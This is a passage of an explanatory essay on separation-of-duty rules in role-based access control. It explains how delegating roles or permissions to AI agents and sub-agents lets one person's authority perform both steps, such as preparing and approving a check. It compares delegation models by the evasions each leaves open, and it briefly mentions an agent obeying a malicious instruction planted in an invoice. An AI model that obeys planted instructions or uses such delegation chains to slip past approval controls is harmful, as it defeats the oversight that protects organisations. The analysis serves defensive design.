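# Delegating to AI agents under separation of duty: role-based delegation models and how delegation chains defeat the rule

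## Roles, separation of duty and delegation

Separation of duty is a rule that no single person may perform all of certain steps in a task. Organizations used it long before computers, mostly to prevent fraud and catch errors. Ahn and Sandhu illustrate it with purchase orders in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*. Someone who both prepares and approves orders can easily approve a false one and pocket the money. If two people must take part, fraud is still possible, but it requires a conspiracy, which is more likely to be discovered. This protection depends on two different people actually performing the steps.

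Delegation means letting another party use one's authority. For example, a sick employee hands her duties to a colleague so that the work can go on. Increasingly, the recipient is an AI agent, a program that acts toward a goal with little human supervision, and it may hand parts of the task to other agents. Delegation can defeat separation of duty if nobody designs the two together. Much of the theory on how they interact concerns role-based access control systems.

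### Role-based access control

In role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as Treasurer or Clerk, and assigns people to those roles. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) sets out the version that most later work cites. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) presents a draft standard for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), based on that version and related models. The American National Standards Institute adopted the model in 2004, according to NIST, and a revision followed in 2012.

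In these models, a user is a person, a role is a job function, and a permission is an approval to perform an operation on an object, such as reading a file or debiting an account. User assignment is a set of user-role pairs, and permission assignment is a set of permission-role pairs. Both are many-to-many, so Alice may have several roles and the role Treasurer may have several members. Users get permissions only through roles. Alice can approve checks only because user assignment contains the pair (Alice, Treasurer) and permission assignment contains the pair (approve check, Treasurer). Roles save administrators work because people change jobs more often than the jobs themselves change. When Alice moves to another department, an administrator deletes one pair instead of finding and removing each of her permissions.

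To use a role, a person opens a session and activates some or all of the roles she holds. The session has the combined permissions of the active roles and belongs to one user for as long as it lasts. Someone with a powerful role can leave it inactive during routine work.

Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which members of a senior role get all the permissions of the roles below it. In Sandhu and colleagues' hospital example, a primary-care physician has the permissions of a physician, who has those of a health-care provider. A hierarchy spares the administrator repetition, but it can also combine permissions in ways nobody chose. In their second example, a project supervisor is above both programmer and test engineer. If the organization declares programmer and test engineer mutually exclusive, so that no one may be both, the supervisor breaks the rule by holding a single role. Sandhu and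 colleagues think this is acceptable in some cases and not in others, and their model permits either.

### Static and dynamic separation of duty

Static separation of duty limits which combinations of roles a person may hold. Ferraiolo and colleagues define it with a pair (*rs*, *n*), where *rs* is a set of roles and *n* is at least two. No user may hold *n* or more roles from the set. With the set {Billing Clerk, Accounts Receivable Clerk} and *n* = 2, no one may hold both roles. With four purchasing roles and *n* = 3, an employee may hold any two of the four. Inherited roles also count, so an Accounts Receivable Supervisor, who inherits the Accounts Receivable Clerk role, cannot be a Billing Clerk either. The software applies the rule when an administrator assigns a role, which is simple to enforce but rigid in an office with few staff.

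Dynamic separation of duty lets a person hold conflicting roles but restricts how she uses them. Ferraiolo and colleagues again use a pair (*rs*, *n*), but here they apply it to the roles active in a session. Their example is a store employee who is both Cashier and Cashier Supervisor. The supervisor's job includes acknowledging corrections to a cashier's open drawer, so the employee may do either job but may not have both roles active at once.

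A rule about sessions does not by itself stop someone from preparing an order in a morning session and approving it in an afternoon one. Ahn and Sandhu describe another dynamic form of separation of duty that prevents this, in which a user may carry out conflicting operations, but only on distinct objects. Alice may then prepare one order and approve a different one. To enforce this, the software must keep a history of who performed which step on each object. Sandhu and colleagues regarded control over such sequences of operations as outside RBAC proper, and expected designers to build it as a layer on top.

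The effectiveness of separation of duty also depends on who the two people are. Ferraiolo and colleagues observe that organizations give the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests to make collusion less likely. Two employees who report to different managers are a better safeguard than two who work side by side.

### How delegation differs from assignment

Barka and Sandhu, in *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, describe delegation as one active entity in a system (the delegator) giving another (the delegatee) the authority to carry out some functions on the delegator's behalf. Wang, Li and Chen (2008), in *On the Security of Delegation in Access Control Systems*, distinguish two ways of delegating a role, grant and transfer. The delegatee gains the role in both, but the delegator keeps it in a grant and loses it in a transfer until she revokes the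 delegation.

An administrator and a delegator can both make Bob a Treasurer. The administrator does so through an administrative role, whose permissions are to assign and remove other people's roles, and she need not be a Treasurer herself. Sandhu and colleagues describe a configuration in which administrators manage the ordinary roles but cannot use any of them. In the model of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, a delegator can pass on only a role of which she is a member. Assignment normally happens centrally, while delegation lets ordinary users decide who receives a role, subject to any rules the organization sets. Wang and colleagues stress that an organization cannot trust all of its users.

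Assignment and delegation also leave different records. Assignment adds Bob to the list of Treasurers, while delegation leaves him off that list and creates a separate entry showing that Alice lent him the role. Wang and colleagues write the combined test roughly as follows: user *u* has authority for role *r* if the pair (*u*, *r*) is in the membership relation, or if some other user *u′* has delegated *r* to *u*. Either condition gives Bob the same access to the checkbook, but the difference matters for separation of duty because delegated authority still belongs to someone else.

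The performer of a step is the person or agent that carries it out. The source is the person whose own role membership supplies the authority for it. When Alice approves a payment using her own role, she is both. When Bob approves one using a role that Alice delegated to him, Bob is the performer and Alice is the source.

### AI agents and the identities they act under

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes AI agents as systems that can make decisions autonomously and act on them, with limited human supervision, in pursuit of complex goals. For access control, it matters that an agent sends requests to other software, for example to read a file or debit an account, and that the other software must allow or refuse each request.

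A sub-agent is an agent that received its task and authority from another agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges the parties in five layers: the human user, the organization that deploys the agent, the main agent that plans the work, the sub-agents, and the tools and services that execute the requests. Legitimate authority starts with the human. A delegation chain runs from a source through one or more agents to the performer, and each step where authority passes from one party to the next is a hop. The word "chain" simplifies slightly, because Surapani and colleagues note that the paths can branch and merge. Even an unbranched chain goes beyond the model of Wang and colleagues, who assume for simplicity that a delegatee cannot pass a role on.

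The older literature is inconsistent about whether an agent counts as a user. Sandhu and colleagues defined a user as a human being but noted that the concept could extend to autonomous agents. Ferraiolo and colleagues noted the same but considered only people, while Barka and Sandhu included agents in the definition. Including agents seems harmless for permissions but is risky for separation of duty, because a rule that requires two different users would then accept Alice and her agent. Sandhu and colleagues had already warned that separation controls break down if one person has two user identifiers, so identifiers and people must correspond one to one. Giving Alice's agent its own identifier deliberately breaks that correspondence. There are good reasons to do this, but the system then needs some other record that ties the agent to her.

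An agent can act under three identities. The terms for them come from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standards document by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. OAuth is a widely used protocol in which a program obtains a token, a piece of data it presents to a service to show what it is allowed to do.

An agent may use its user's identity, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The service that receives the agent's token cannot tell the agent from the user within the rights that the token covers. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, reports that this is common practice: people give their own credentials to agents, and many agents run on a user's computer under that user's account. The software company Red Hat adds that when an impersonating agent calls other agents, the audit trail shows only one identity. Red Hat also objects that such an agent inherits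 everything its user can do. That is often true, but impersonation does not require it. Jones and colleagues allow tokens to be limited in scope and time, or even to a single use, though these limits do not help the service tell the agent from its user.

Alternatively, the agent can keep its own identity while acting on the user's behalf. Jones and colleagues reserve the word "delegation" for this arrangement. A token can then name both the user and the agent exercising the user's rights, although they let each deployment decide whether to issue such tokens. Access-control researchers use "delegation" for any lending of authority, so in their sense an agent that impersonates the user is also a delegatee.

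The last possibility is a standing account. An administrator creates an account for the agent and assigns it roles, much as for a new employee, and the agent acts for no particular user. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, explicitly includes agents that run from start to finish with no active user. Such an agent has no human source, since its authority comes from the decision of an administrator who may never have held the role. Some designs forbid this arrangement. Red Hat's demonstration system, for example, refuses every agent request that has no user behind it.

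*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent can also switch between these identities, working independently at some times and for a user at others. For example, an agent might reconcile accounts overnight under its standing account and draft payments for Alice by day. If the log contained only the agent's name, it would not show which kind of authority the agent used for each action.

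NIST's blog post favors giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, bound to the user or system that operates them. How to bind them is less settled. Booth and colleagues' open questions included how to handle authority in "on behalf of" cases and how to tie an agent's identity to a human's. In November 2026, NIST's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments received, and NIST was still asking for more. For now, organizations that deploy agents largely have to make these choices themselves.

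### Two Treasurers and a check

Wang and colleagues use the example of a company that issues checks in two steps, prepare and approve, which two different Treasurers must perform. A task divided into ordered steps is a workflow, and one run of it, such as issuing one check, is an instance. Wang and colleagues write the rule that the two users must differ as ct⟨*s*<sub>pre</sub>, *s*<sub>app</sub>, ≠⟩. When somebody tries to approve a check, the software looks up who prepared it and tests whether the two users differ.

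Preparing and approving a check require the same role, so neither a static rule nor a rule about active roles has a pair of conflicting roles to keep apart. Alice may prepare one check and approve the next, but she may not prepare and approve the same check. This separation therefore needs a dynamic rule that applies case by case.

Alice and Carol are Treasurers. Bob is a Clerk, who can perform neither step unless a Treasurer lends him the role, and the company permits that so that checks still go out when a Treasurer is ill. (Alice and Bob come from Wang and colleagues; Carol and the agents are additions.) Agents A1 and A2 work for Alice. Agent S serves both Alice and Carol. If A1 prepares a check, the identity it acts under determines what the company can later find out:

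| Identity A1 acts under | Name on the "prepare" step | Source of the Treasurer role |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's own (impersonation) | Alice | Alice |
| A1's own, on Alice's behalf | A1, acting for Alice | Alice |
| A1's standing account | A1 | No person; an administrator made A1 a Treasurer |

Now suppose that A1 prepares a check and A2 approves it, both with authority from Alice. There are two performers and one source, and the agents' interests don't diverge because both work for Alice. If S instead prepares a check for Alice and approves it for Carol, one performer has two sources. The phrase "two different Treasurers" was clear enough when performer and source were nearly always the same person, so the company never had to choose which it meant. Sub-agents make the phrase even harder to apply, because A1 may pass the preparation to a sub-agent that Alice has never heard of. If the company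 has checked a rule for Alice, does the rule still hold for what her agents and their sub-agents do?

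## Deciding what can be delegated

Whether the rule still holds for Alice's agents depends partly on what she may delegate to them. She could delegate the whole Treasurer role or only the right to prepare checks, for a month or an afternoon, and A1 might or might not be allowed to delegate it further. Access-control researchers worked through most of these choices between 2000 and 2007, usually with people as delegatees. Their models are still useful for agents because each one determines what the software records about a delegation, and the software can enforce a separation-of-duty rule only with the information it has.

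### The dimensions of delegation

The framework that Barka and Sandhu published in 2000 breaks delegation down into nine characteristics. Seven of them concern what the delegator hands over and how:

- Permanence: a temporary delegation ends after a set time. A permanent one makes the delegatee the delegator's replacement, and only the security office can give the role back to her.
- Monotonicity: the delegation is either a grant, which Barka and Sandhu call monotonic, or a transfer, which they call non-monotonic.
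- Totality: the delegator lends all of the role's permissions or only some.
- Administration: the delegator makes the delegation herself or nominates a third party to make it for her. Barka and Sandhu call this third party an "agent", but their example is another professor.
- Levels: the delegatee may or may not delegate further, and there may be a limit on how many times.
- Multiple delegation: the delegator may lend the role to one party at a time or to several.
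- Agreement: the delegatee has to accept first, or has no say.

The other two concern withdrawal: who may revoke a delegation, and whether revoking it also removes whatever the delegatee passed on.

Nine characteristics with two options each allow 512 combinations. Barka and Sandhu reduced the number by asking which ones businesses would find useful. For permanent delegation they kept only one, in which the delegator herself hands over the whole role and loses it. For temporary delegation they kept several, but dropped every version with more than one hop because multi-step delegation is "a very complicated issue". That simplification was reasonable for professors and secretaries, but it doesn't cover the case of a main agent that divides its work among sub-agents.

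Permanent delegation to an agent, A1, would make it a Treasurer with the same standing Alice had, giving the company a permanent Treasurer account that no administrator decided to create. If the security office later reinstated Alice, the list would show two Treasurers with one person behind both. A company with a two-Treasurer rule therefore has good reason to forbid permanent delegation to agents.

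Nominating a third party to delegate on one's behalf could become common, since a planning agent does roughly this when it hands out work to sub-agents. Barka and Sandhu's third party usually cannot delegate to himself, which prevents the most obvious abuse. But suppose Alice and Carol both nominate S. S could delegate Alice's authority to a sub-agent that prepares a check, and Carol's to another that approves it. Two different sub-agents would then be acting on authority from two different people, but a single program would have chosen both sub-agents and told them what to do.

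### A whole role for one hop

The simplest model is RBDM0, short for role-based delegation model zero. Barka and Sandhu, in *A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions*, divide user assignment (UA) into two relations, where *U* is the set of users and *R* the set of roles:

- UAO ⊆ *U* × *R* contains the original members, whom an administrator assigned.
- UAD ⊆ *U* × *R* contains the delegated members, whom an original member brought in.

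UA is the union of the two, and no pair may appear in both. Each entry in UAD expires after a set duration. Another relation, can-delegate ⊆ *R* × *R*, determines which delegations are allowed. If (*a*, *b*) is in can-delegate, an original member of role *a* may make an original member of role *b* a delegated member of *a*. The two roles must differ, because delegating a role to people who already have it would be meaningless.

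Suppose the company creates a role called Assistant for its agents and puts (Treasurer, Clerk) and (Treasurer, Assistant) in can-delegate. Alice can then add (A1, Treasurer) to UAD for two hours. Delegation in RBDM0 is total, so A1 may do everything a Treasurer may do. Only original members can delegate a role, so A1 cannot delegate Treasurer to a sub-agent.

This is easy to understand and audit, since nobody is ever more than one hop from a source. Forgotten delegations also expire automatically. But Barka and Sandhu warn that expiry is not enough for security, because a delegatee can do great harm before the time runs out. An agent might need only seconds to prepare and approve a check, so a two-hour limit offers little protection here.

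A worse problem for separation of duty is that RBDM0's entry (A1, Treasurer) does not mention Alice, who delegated the role. Barka and Sandhu left the delegator out on purpose. Delegations expire automatically and any original member of the role can revoke them, so nobody has to keep track of who made them. Suppose A1 prepares a check and A2 approves it. UAD contains (A1, Treasurer) and (A2, Treasurer) whether Alice delegated the role to both agents or Alice delegated it to A1 and Carol delegated it to A2. A company might accept Carol's involvement as a real second opinion and would surely reject the version with Alice alone, but the software cannot distinguish the two cases. The model of Wang and colleagues avoids this by storing the delegator in each entry, as in (Alice, A1, Treasurer, "g"), where "g" stands for a grant. Agent S can then hold the role from Alice and Carol at the same time,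 as two separate entries.

The one-hop limit also covers only the hops that the software records. If A1 lets a sub-agent use A1's credentials, the sub-agent acts as A1 and the software adds no new entry. Barka and Sandhu sketch an extension with a separate relation, UADD, for members at a second hop. UADD also consists of user-role pairs, so it shows that a sub-agent is two hops away but not from whom.

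### Junior roles in a hierarchy

RBDM0 treats roles as a flat list. *Role-Based Delegation Model/ Hierarchical Roles (RBDM1)*, by Barka and Sandhu, adds a role hierarchy and so distinguishes explicit members, who hold a role directly, from implicit members, who hold a role senior to it. Members may delegate downward, to members of a junior role, or across, to members of a role that is neither senior nor junior to their own. Barka and Sandhu exclude upward delegation as useless because senior roles already inherit all the permissions of the roles below them. *Fine-grained role-based delegation in presence of the hybrid role hierarchy* (2006) disputes this for hierarchies in which senior roles do not always inherit those permissions.

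If (*x*, *y*) is in can-delegate, an original member of *x* may now lend *x*, or any role junior to *x*, to an original member of *y*. This lets members delegate part of a job. Suppose the company puts two narrower roles, Preparer and Approver, below Treasurer. Alice is an implicit Preparer, so she can lend A1 the Preparer role alone. A1 can then prepare checks but cannot approve any, which is better than lending it the whole Treasurer role.

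Barka and Sandhu had to decide whether implicit members of a role count as members for delegation, and either answer causes problems. In their example, project lead Alice may delegate her role to members of the Engineering role. Dan is an explicit member, while Bob and Charlie are implicit members because they hold more senior engineering roles. If only explicit membership counted, Alice could delegate her role to Dan but not to Bob or Charlie. Barka and Sandhu chose the most liberal reading, which counts all forms of membership for both the person delegating a role and the person receiving it.

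The liberal reading is convenient, but it lets more people delegate. If the company has a Finance Director above Treasurer, she is an implicit Treasurer, so she may lend Preparer to one agent and Approver to another even though she is not on the list of Treasurers. If she lends her own role to A2, A2 also becomes an implicit delegated Treasurer, and an auditor who searches UAD for "Treasurer" will miss A2. RBDM1 keeps RBDM0's pairs, so it still does not record who lent what.

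### Several hops

*A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation* (Zhang, Ahn and Chu, 2003) addresses multi-step delegation. In its example, John, the director of a police department, wants a project leader, Cathy, and her staff to work with another project. Unless Cathy can pass on what John delegates to her, a security officer has to take part in every collaboration, in an organization that works around the clock. Companies whose agents create sub-agents have the same problem, but their delegations happen much faster.

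Their model, RDM2000, introduces a delegation relation between memberships, DLGT ⊆ UA × UA. An entry ((*u*, *r*), (*u′*, *r′*)) means that user *u*, acting in role *r*, delegated role *r′* to user *u′*. Suppose Alice lends the Treasurer role to A1, which passes it to a sub-agent, A3:

- ((Alice, Treasurer), (A1, Treasurer)) is an original user delegation, because Alice is an original member.
- ((A1, Treasurer), (A3, Treasurer)) is a delegated user delegation, because A1 has the role only on loan.

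Linking these entries gives a delegation path, (Alice, Treasurer) → (A1, Treasurer) → (A3, Treasurer). A path always starts with an original member, so following A3's path back leads to Alice. All paths from the same starting point together form a delegation tree. If Alice also lends the role to A2, the tree gets a second branch.

The relation can_delegate now has three parts, (*r*, *cr*, *n*), where *r* is the role, *cr* is a condition on the roles the delegatee must already have, and *n* is the maximum depth. Depth is the number of hops from the original member. The software permits a delegation only if the delegator's depth is less than *n*. With *n* = 2, Alice (depth 0) may delegate to A1, and A1 (depth 1) may delegate to A3, but A3 (depth 2) may not delegate to anyone. Setting *n* = 1 gives the one-hop rule of RBDM0.

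A depth limit does not restrict how many agents each delegator can appoint. With *n* = 2, Alice could lend her role to ten agents and each of those to ten more, creating 110 performers with different names whose authority all comes from her. Zhang, Ahn and Chu recognize this weakness and add a yes-or-no switch to each delegation that controls whether the delegatee may delegate further. The switch helps, but it leaves the decision to Alice, the person the company wants to constrain.

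RDM2000 therefore records the information that RBDM0 lacks, but does not check it when a user performs a step. Its access rule gives a user the permissions of any role active in the session, whether an administrator assigned the role or another user delegated it. If A1 prepares a check and A2 approves it, the software permits both steps, even though both delegation paths begin with Alice.

Zhang, Ahn and Chu provide integrity rules, which can block a delegation before it takes effect. One enforces static separation of duty by refusing to lend a role to anyone who already has a conflicting role. If Alice is a Preparer, Carol is an Approver and nobody may be both, agent S cannot receive both roles. But the rule checks only the delegatee's own roles. Alice can lend Preparer to agent A1 and Carol can lend Approver to agent A2, and Alice then directs both the agent that prepares and the agent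 that approves.

Another integrity rule prevents two "conflicting users" from having the same role. If the company declared A1 and A2 to be conflicting users, they could not both be Treasurers, even to help with unrelated checks. If it declared Alice and A1 conflicting, she could not lend A1 the role at all. These rules are too coarse for a separation that applies to each check individually, and Zhang, Ahn and Chu left a full treatment of constraints to later work.

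Two of their simplifications matter for agents. A user cannot receive a role that it already has, so S can borrow the Treasurer role from Alice or from Carol but not from both at once. This is inconvenient for a shared agent, but it gives each borrowed role one path and one source. They also exclude administrative roles from delegation, because delegating them would make it difficult to control the spread of ordinary roles. An organization should probably keep that exclusion for agents. An agent with a borrowed administrative role could appoint new Treasurers, who would appear as original members, with no path back to whoever delegated the administrative role.

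### Part of a role

In the models so far, Alice can lend part of her job only if an administrator has already created a smaller role for that part. Zhang, Oh and Sandhu (2003), in *PBDM*, let the delegator pick individual permissions. PBDM stands for permission-based delegation model and comes in three versions. In the basic one, PBDM0, Alice lends A1 the right to prepare checks as follows:

1. She creates a temporary delegation role, D1.
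2. She assigns the permission "prepare check" to D1.
3. She assigns A1 to D1.

The software keeps such delegation roles (DTR) apart from regular roles (RR). A delegation role has one owner, and no regular role may be senior to it, since members of the senior role would inherit the borrowed permissions. The owner can only put in permissions she has. If Alice owns D1, then permissions_d(D1) ⊆ permission\*(Alice), where permission\*(Alice) is the set of all permissions she has from her regular roles and from roles that others lent her. The relation can_delegate gains a fourth part, the range of permissions that can be delegated. For example, the entry (Treasurer, Assistant, {prepare check}, 1) lets a Treasurer lend that one permission to an Assistant for one hop.

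The argument for partial delegation is least privilege, the principle that a party should have no more authority than its task requires. If A1 makes a mistake or follows a malicious instruction in an invoice, it can at worst prepare a bad check. But partial delegation can also make an evasion of separation of duty look like compliance. If the range includes both permissions, Alice can create D1 with "prepare check" for A1 and D2 with "approve check" for A2. The duties look separated because neither agent has both permissions, but both delegation roles belong to Alice.

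The ownership record shows this, so the software could compare the owners of D1 and D2 and refuse the approval. The comparison becomes unreliable once A1 delegates to a sub-agent, because A1 owns any delegation role it creates. Someone then has to work out where A1 got the permission. If Alice and Carol have both delegated "prepare check" to A1, the set permission\*(A1) contains that permission only once and doesn't record whose authority A1 passed on.

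Zhang, Oh and Sandhu were concerned that a malicious user in PBDM0 could give powerful permissions to a low-level user without the administrator's knowledge, because administrators cannot manage or monitor the delegation roles that users own. PBDM1 therefore divides each role into a regular part, whose permissions nobody can delegate, and a delegatable part. The same people belong to both parts, and an administrator decides which permissions go in each. Barka and Sandhu had proposed a similar division as an extension of RBDM0, but in their version every delegatee received all of the role's delegatable permissions.

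For a company that lets staff use agents, this division is probably the most valuable option in the role-based models. If "approve check" is in the regular part of the Treasurer role and "prepare check" is in the delegatable part, no agent can be delegated the right to approve, so A2 can no longer approve what A1 prepared. Alice still can, and a rule that compares only the names of performers will treat A1 and Alice as different users. The division therefore guarantees that at least one Treasurer looks at the check, but a second may not. It also doesn't stop an agent that impersonates Alice, because the software treats the agent's approval as hers.

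In PBDM2, an administrator sets up delegation from one role to another, so individual users own no delegation roles. An administrator could delegate "prepare check" from Treasurer to Assistant, and all agents in the Assistant role could then prepare checks. This gives the organization firm central control, but no particular Treasurer is the source when A1 prepares a check, so a rule that compares human sources has nothing to compare. If A1 takes its instructions from Alice and she approves the result, the delegation records contain no sign of a problem.

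Zhang, Oh and Sandhu succeeded in their aim of making delegation flexible, but they listed separation of duty as future work.

### Grant or transfer

RBDM0, RDM2000 and PBDM support only grants. In *Delegation in Role-Based Access Control*, Crampton and Khambhammettu (2006) noted that this was true of existing role-based models in general, and that role hierarchies make transfers hard to enforce because a delegator may have the same junior role by more than one route.

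They define a grant, grantRole(*u*, *v*, *d*), in which user *u* lends role *d* to user *v* and stays authorized for every role in ↓*d*. The symbol ↓*d* means *d* together with all roles junior to it. They then define three kinds of transfer:

- After a strong transfer, *u* has no authority for any role in ↓*d*.
- After a static transfer, *u* loses each role in ↓*d* unless an administrator has also assigned her some other role that includes it.
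- After a dynamic transfer, *u* loses each role in ↓*d* unless she has activated some other role that includes it.

Suppose Alice has two roles, Treasurer and Payroll Lead. Both are senior to Preparer, but only Treasurer is senior to Approver. She transfers the Treasurer role to A1. If the transfer is strong, she can neither prepare nor approve checks. If it is static, she can still prepare them as Payroll Lead. If it is dynamic, she can prepare them only while her Payroll Lead role is active.

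A transfer is attractive for separation of duty because, unlike a grant, it does not multiply authority. A grant lets Alice, A1 and A2 all be Treasurers at once, but after a transfer to A1, Alice no longer has the role and cannot also lend it to A2. The benefit is smaller in the static and dynamic forms of transfer. In the example, Alice could prepare a check as Payroll Lead, and A1 could approve it with the role she transferred. Only the strong transfer prevents the two from working on the same check at the same time, and even that fails if Alice takes the role back between the steps, an attack that a later section examines.

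Transfers also work better when the person delegating is absent than when she wants help. A Treasurer who is ill does not need her role, but one who uses an agent usually wants to keep working and to correct its mistakes. Most delegations to agents will therefore probably be grants, so organizations should not rely on a transfer to keep the two steps apart.

### One step in one case

A role covers every check the company issues, but Alice may want help with only one. Workflow systems offer a smaller unit to delegate, a single step in a single workflow instance.

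*DW-RBAC* (2007) responds to the criticism that workflow systems are inflexible because they lack support for delegation. It extends RBAC so that one user can delegate to another within a workflow and revoke the delegation later. It gives separate formal definitions for asserting, accepting, executing and revoking a delegation. Acceptance is the two-sided agreement in Barka and Sandhu's framework, and it matters in a workflow because somebody has to be responsible for the next step. Gaaloul, Proper and Charoy argue that role-based models are inherently limited when people delegate tasks, and they propose a security model with constraints specific to task delegation.

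In the check example, the software could store a task delegation in a form such as (Alice, A1, prepare, check 1042). A1 may then prepare only that check, and its authority can end when it finishes the step, so the company does not have to guess a suitable duration. People would find it tedious to create a delegation for every check, but software can do it automatically when Alice assigns the work.

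The record also contains the source, performer, step and instance, which are all a case-by-case rule needs. If Alice adds (Alice, A2, approve, check 1042), the software can find both entries for check 1042 and detect that Alice's name is in each. With a borrowed role, it would first have to determine which of several possible loans A1 was using. Someone still has to write the rule that compares the entries, because the record does not enforce anything by itself. Schaad and Sohr, who partly implemented delegation, revocation and separation of duty in SAP Research's workflow software, had already observed in formal work that delegation and revocation features can circumvent separation of duty.

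### Delegation types proposed for agents

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose six types of delegation for AI agents. They draw on the legal idea of delegation as a contract and on earlier logics of distributed authorization. Most of the types have close relatives among the models above:

| Type | When the agent may act | Counterpart in the role-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Whenever the delegator may | Total delegation in RBDM0, but for one role only |
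| Scoped | For some of the delegator's actions or resources | Junior roles in RBDM1, chosen permissions in PBDM |
| Conditional | While stated conditions hold, such as a location | Partial: RDM2000 sets conditions on the delegatee's roles |
| Depth-bounded | Within a limited number of further hops | Maximum depth in RDM2000 and PBDM |
| Time-limited | Within a stated period | Durations in RBDM0 |
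| Group | If several parties have authorized the delegation | None |

Even the less familiar types of delegation have precedents. Researchers had studied conditional delegation in workflows by 2005. *Revogação com Downgrade*, by Negrello and Wainer, lets an organization limit the length of chains and attach conditions to accepting a delegation. Group delegation has a forerunner in Li, Mitchell and Winsborough's RT framework, a family of languages for distributed authorization that can express policies requiring several parties to agree. Ibrahim and Li's work seems new in how it combines these ideas: it represents them all as one graph of relationships, adds the graph to an organization's existing access rules, and evaluates it afresh at every request.

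The check works roughly as follows. When Alice delegates to A1, the software adds a link from her to A1, possibly with a condition such as an expiry time. If A1 delegates to A3, the software adds a link between them too. It also places each running agent's session within a scope, such as the accounts department. When A3 asks to open a document, the software looks for a chain of valid links to A3 from a human who may open it, and checks that A3's session is in a matching scope. If any condition along the chain has lapsed, access ends at once. The added delay appears tolerable. In the largest test, with about 786,000 relations, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without the additions, although the mean roughly doubled because some checks were much slower.

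Ibrahim and Li prove that this construction is sound, meaning that whenever an agent has access to a resource, some human has the same permission on it, and there is a valid chain from that human to the agent and an active session in a suitable scope. This guarantee is useful because it rules out agents with no human source, but it applies to each request separately. Alice is a human with the required permission both when A1 prepares a check and when A2 approves it, so the theorem holds for both requests even though the two-Treasurer rule is violated. If S has valid chains from both Alice and Carol, the theorem guarantees only that at least one suitable human exists, not which of them S is acting for.

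Each type of delegation should therefore be judged by how it affects the separation between the two steps. Full delegation is the worst choice because it gives the agent all of Alice's authority, including whatever she could use for the other step. Conditions and time limits reduce the harm a stray agent can do, but A1 and A2 can satisfy the same conditions within the same hour. Depth limits need care because schemes count hops differently. In Ibrahim and Li's scheme, *K* = 0 forbids onward delegation and *K* = 1 permits one further hop. RDM2000 also counts the first hop, so its *n* = 1 corresponds to *K* = 0. An administrator who copies a limit of 1 from RDM2000 to Ibrahim and Li's scheme therefore allows sub-agents by accident.

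Group delegation resembles separation of duty in that Alice and Carol would both have to authorize A1 to handle checks. But they would do so before any particular check exists, and neither would necessarily see the false one. Group delegation would therefore be a sensible requirement for setting up a powerful agent, but a poor substitute for a second person at the approval step. Ibrahim and Li also leave the counting of approvals to a trusted component outside their basic model, so an adopter would have to build that part.

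### Comparing the choices

Limiting what can be delegated preserves the two-Treasurer rule only if neither step can be delegated. If the company does allow delegation, the best combination for the check example seems to be to let a Treasurer delegate only the preparation step, for a single check, while keeping approval in the non-delegatable part of the role and including the delegator's name in every record. Alice could still approve a check that A1 prepared, but the software would have the information needed to stop her.

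| What the company allows | Case for it | Does the record show the human source? | Evasion it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole role, one hop (RBDM0) | Simple, expires automatically | No | A1 prepares and A2 approves, both for Alice |
| Junior role, one hop (RBDM1) | A1 can prepare without being able to approve | No | A Finance Director lends Preparer and Approver to different agents |
| Role over several hops (RDM2000) | Sub-agents can work without an administrator | Yes, at the start of the path | Two branches of Alice's tree perform the two steps |
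| Chosen permissions (PBDM0) | Least privilege | Yes for one hop, not always after that | Alice creates one delegation role for each step |
| Chosen permissions, approval excluded (PBDM1) | An original Treasurer must approve | As in PBDM0 | Alice approves what A1 prepared |
| Role to role (PBDM2) | Central control | No, the delegator is a role | Alice approves what A1 prepared, with no loan on record |
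| Strong transfer of a role | Alice and A1 cannot use the role at the same time | Depends on the model | Alice takes the role back between the steps |
| One step of one check | A1 cannot touch other checks | Yes, if the entry names the delegator | Alice delegates both steps, or approves A1's work herself |
| Conditional or time-limited delegation | Limits harm from a stray agent | Yes, if the chain has one root | A1 and A2 meet the same conditions |
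| Group delegation | Two people must agree to empower the agent | Yes, if the record names them all | Both agree before the check exists |

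## Deciding who may delegate to whom

Suppose the company lets Treasurers delegate the authority to prepare checks but not to approve them. It still has to decide who may receive that authority, and from whom. Without a rule, Alice could lend the Preparer role to an agent that already approves checks. An administrator can also assign a role to an agent directly, without delegation, so the company needs rules for administrators as well as delegators.

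### Rules for administrators

A large enterprise can have thousands of roles and hundreds of thousands of users, too many for a small central team to manage. Local administrators can share the work, but they need limits. In several systems of the 1990s, an officer in charge of a role could add anyone to it, remove anyone from it and change its permissions. Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer (1999), in *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles*, proposed controlling administrators in the same way as everyone else, through roles. Their model has three parts:

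- URA97 governs who may put users into roles and take them out.
- PRA97 governs who may attach permissions to roles and detach them.
- RRA97 governs who may create and delete roles and rearrange the hierarchy.

Different people can decide who holds a role and what that role allows. In a bank, for example, personnel managers would decide who is a teller, while the administrators of the banking software would decide what tellers can do.

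The central rule of URA97 is can_assign ⊆ *AR* × *CR* × 2<sup>*R*</sup>, where *AR* is the set of administrative roles, *CR* the set of prerequisite conditions and 2<sup>*R*</sup> the set of all sets of ordinary roles. An entry (*x*, *y*, *Z*) lets a member of *x* assign any user who satisfies *y* to any role in *Z*. A condition combines roles using "and", "or" and "not". Inherited membership counts, so a Treasurer fails "not Approver" if Treasurer is senior to Approver.

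The paper's example is an engineering department whose members all have the role ED. Project 1 has a basic engineer role, E1. Above it are production engineer (PE1) and quality engineer (QE1), and above both is project lead (PL1). One rule for the project's security officer, PSO1, is:

can_assign(PSO1, ED, [E1, PL1))

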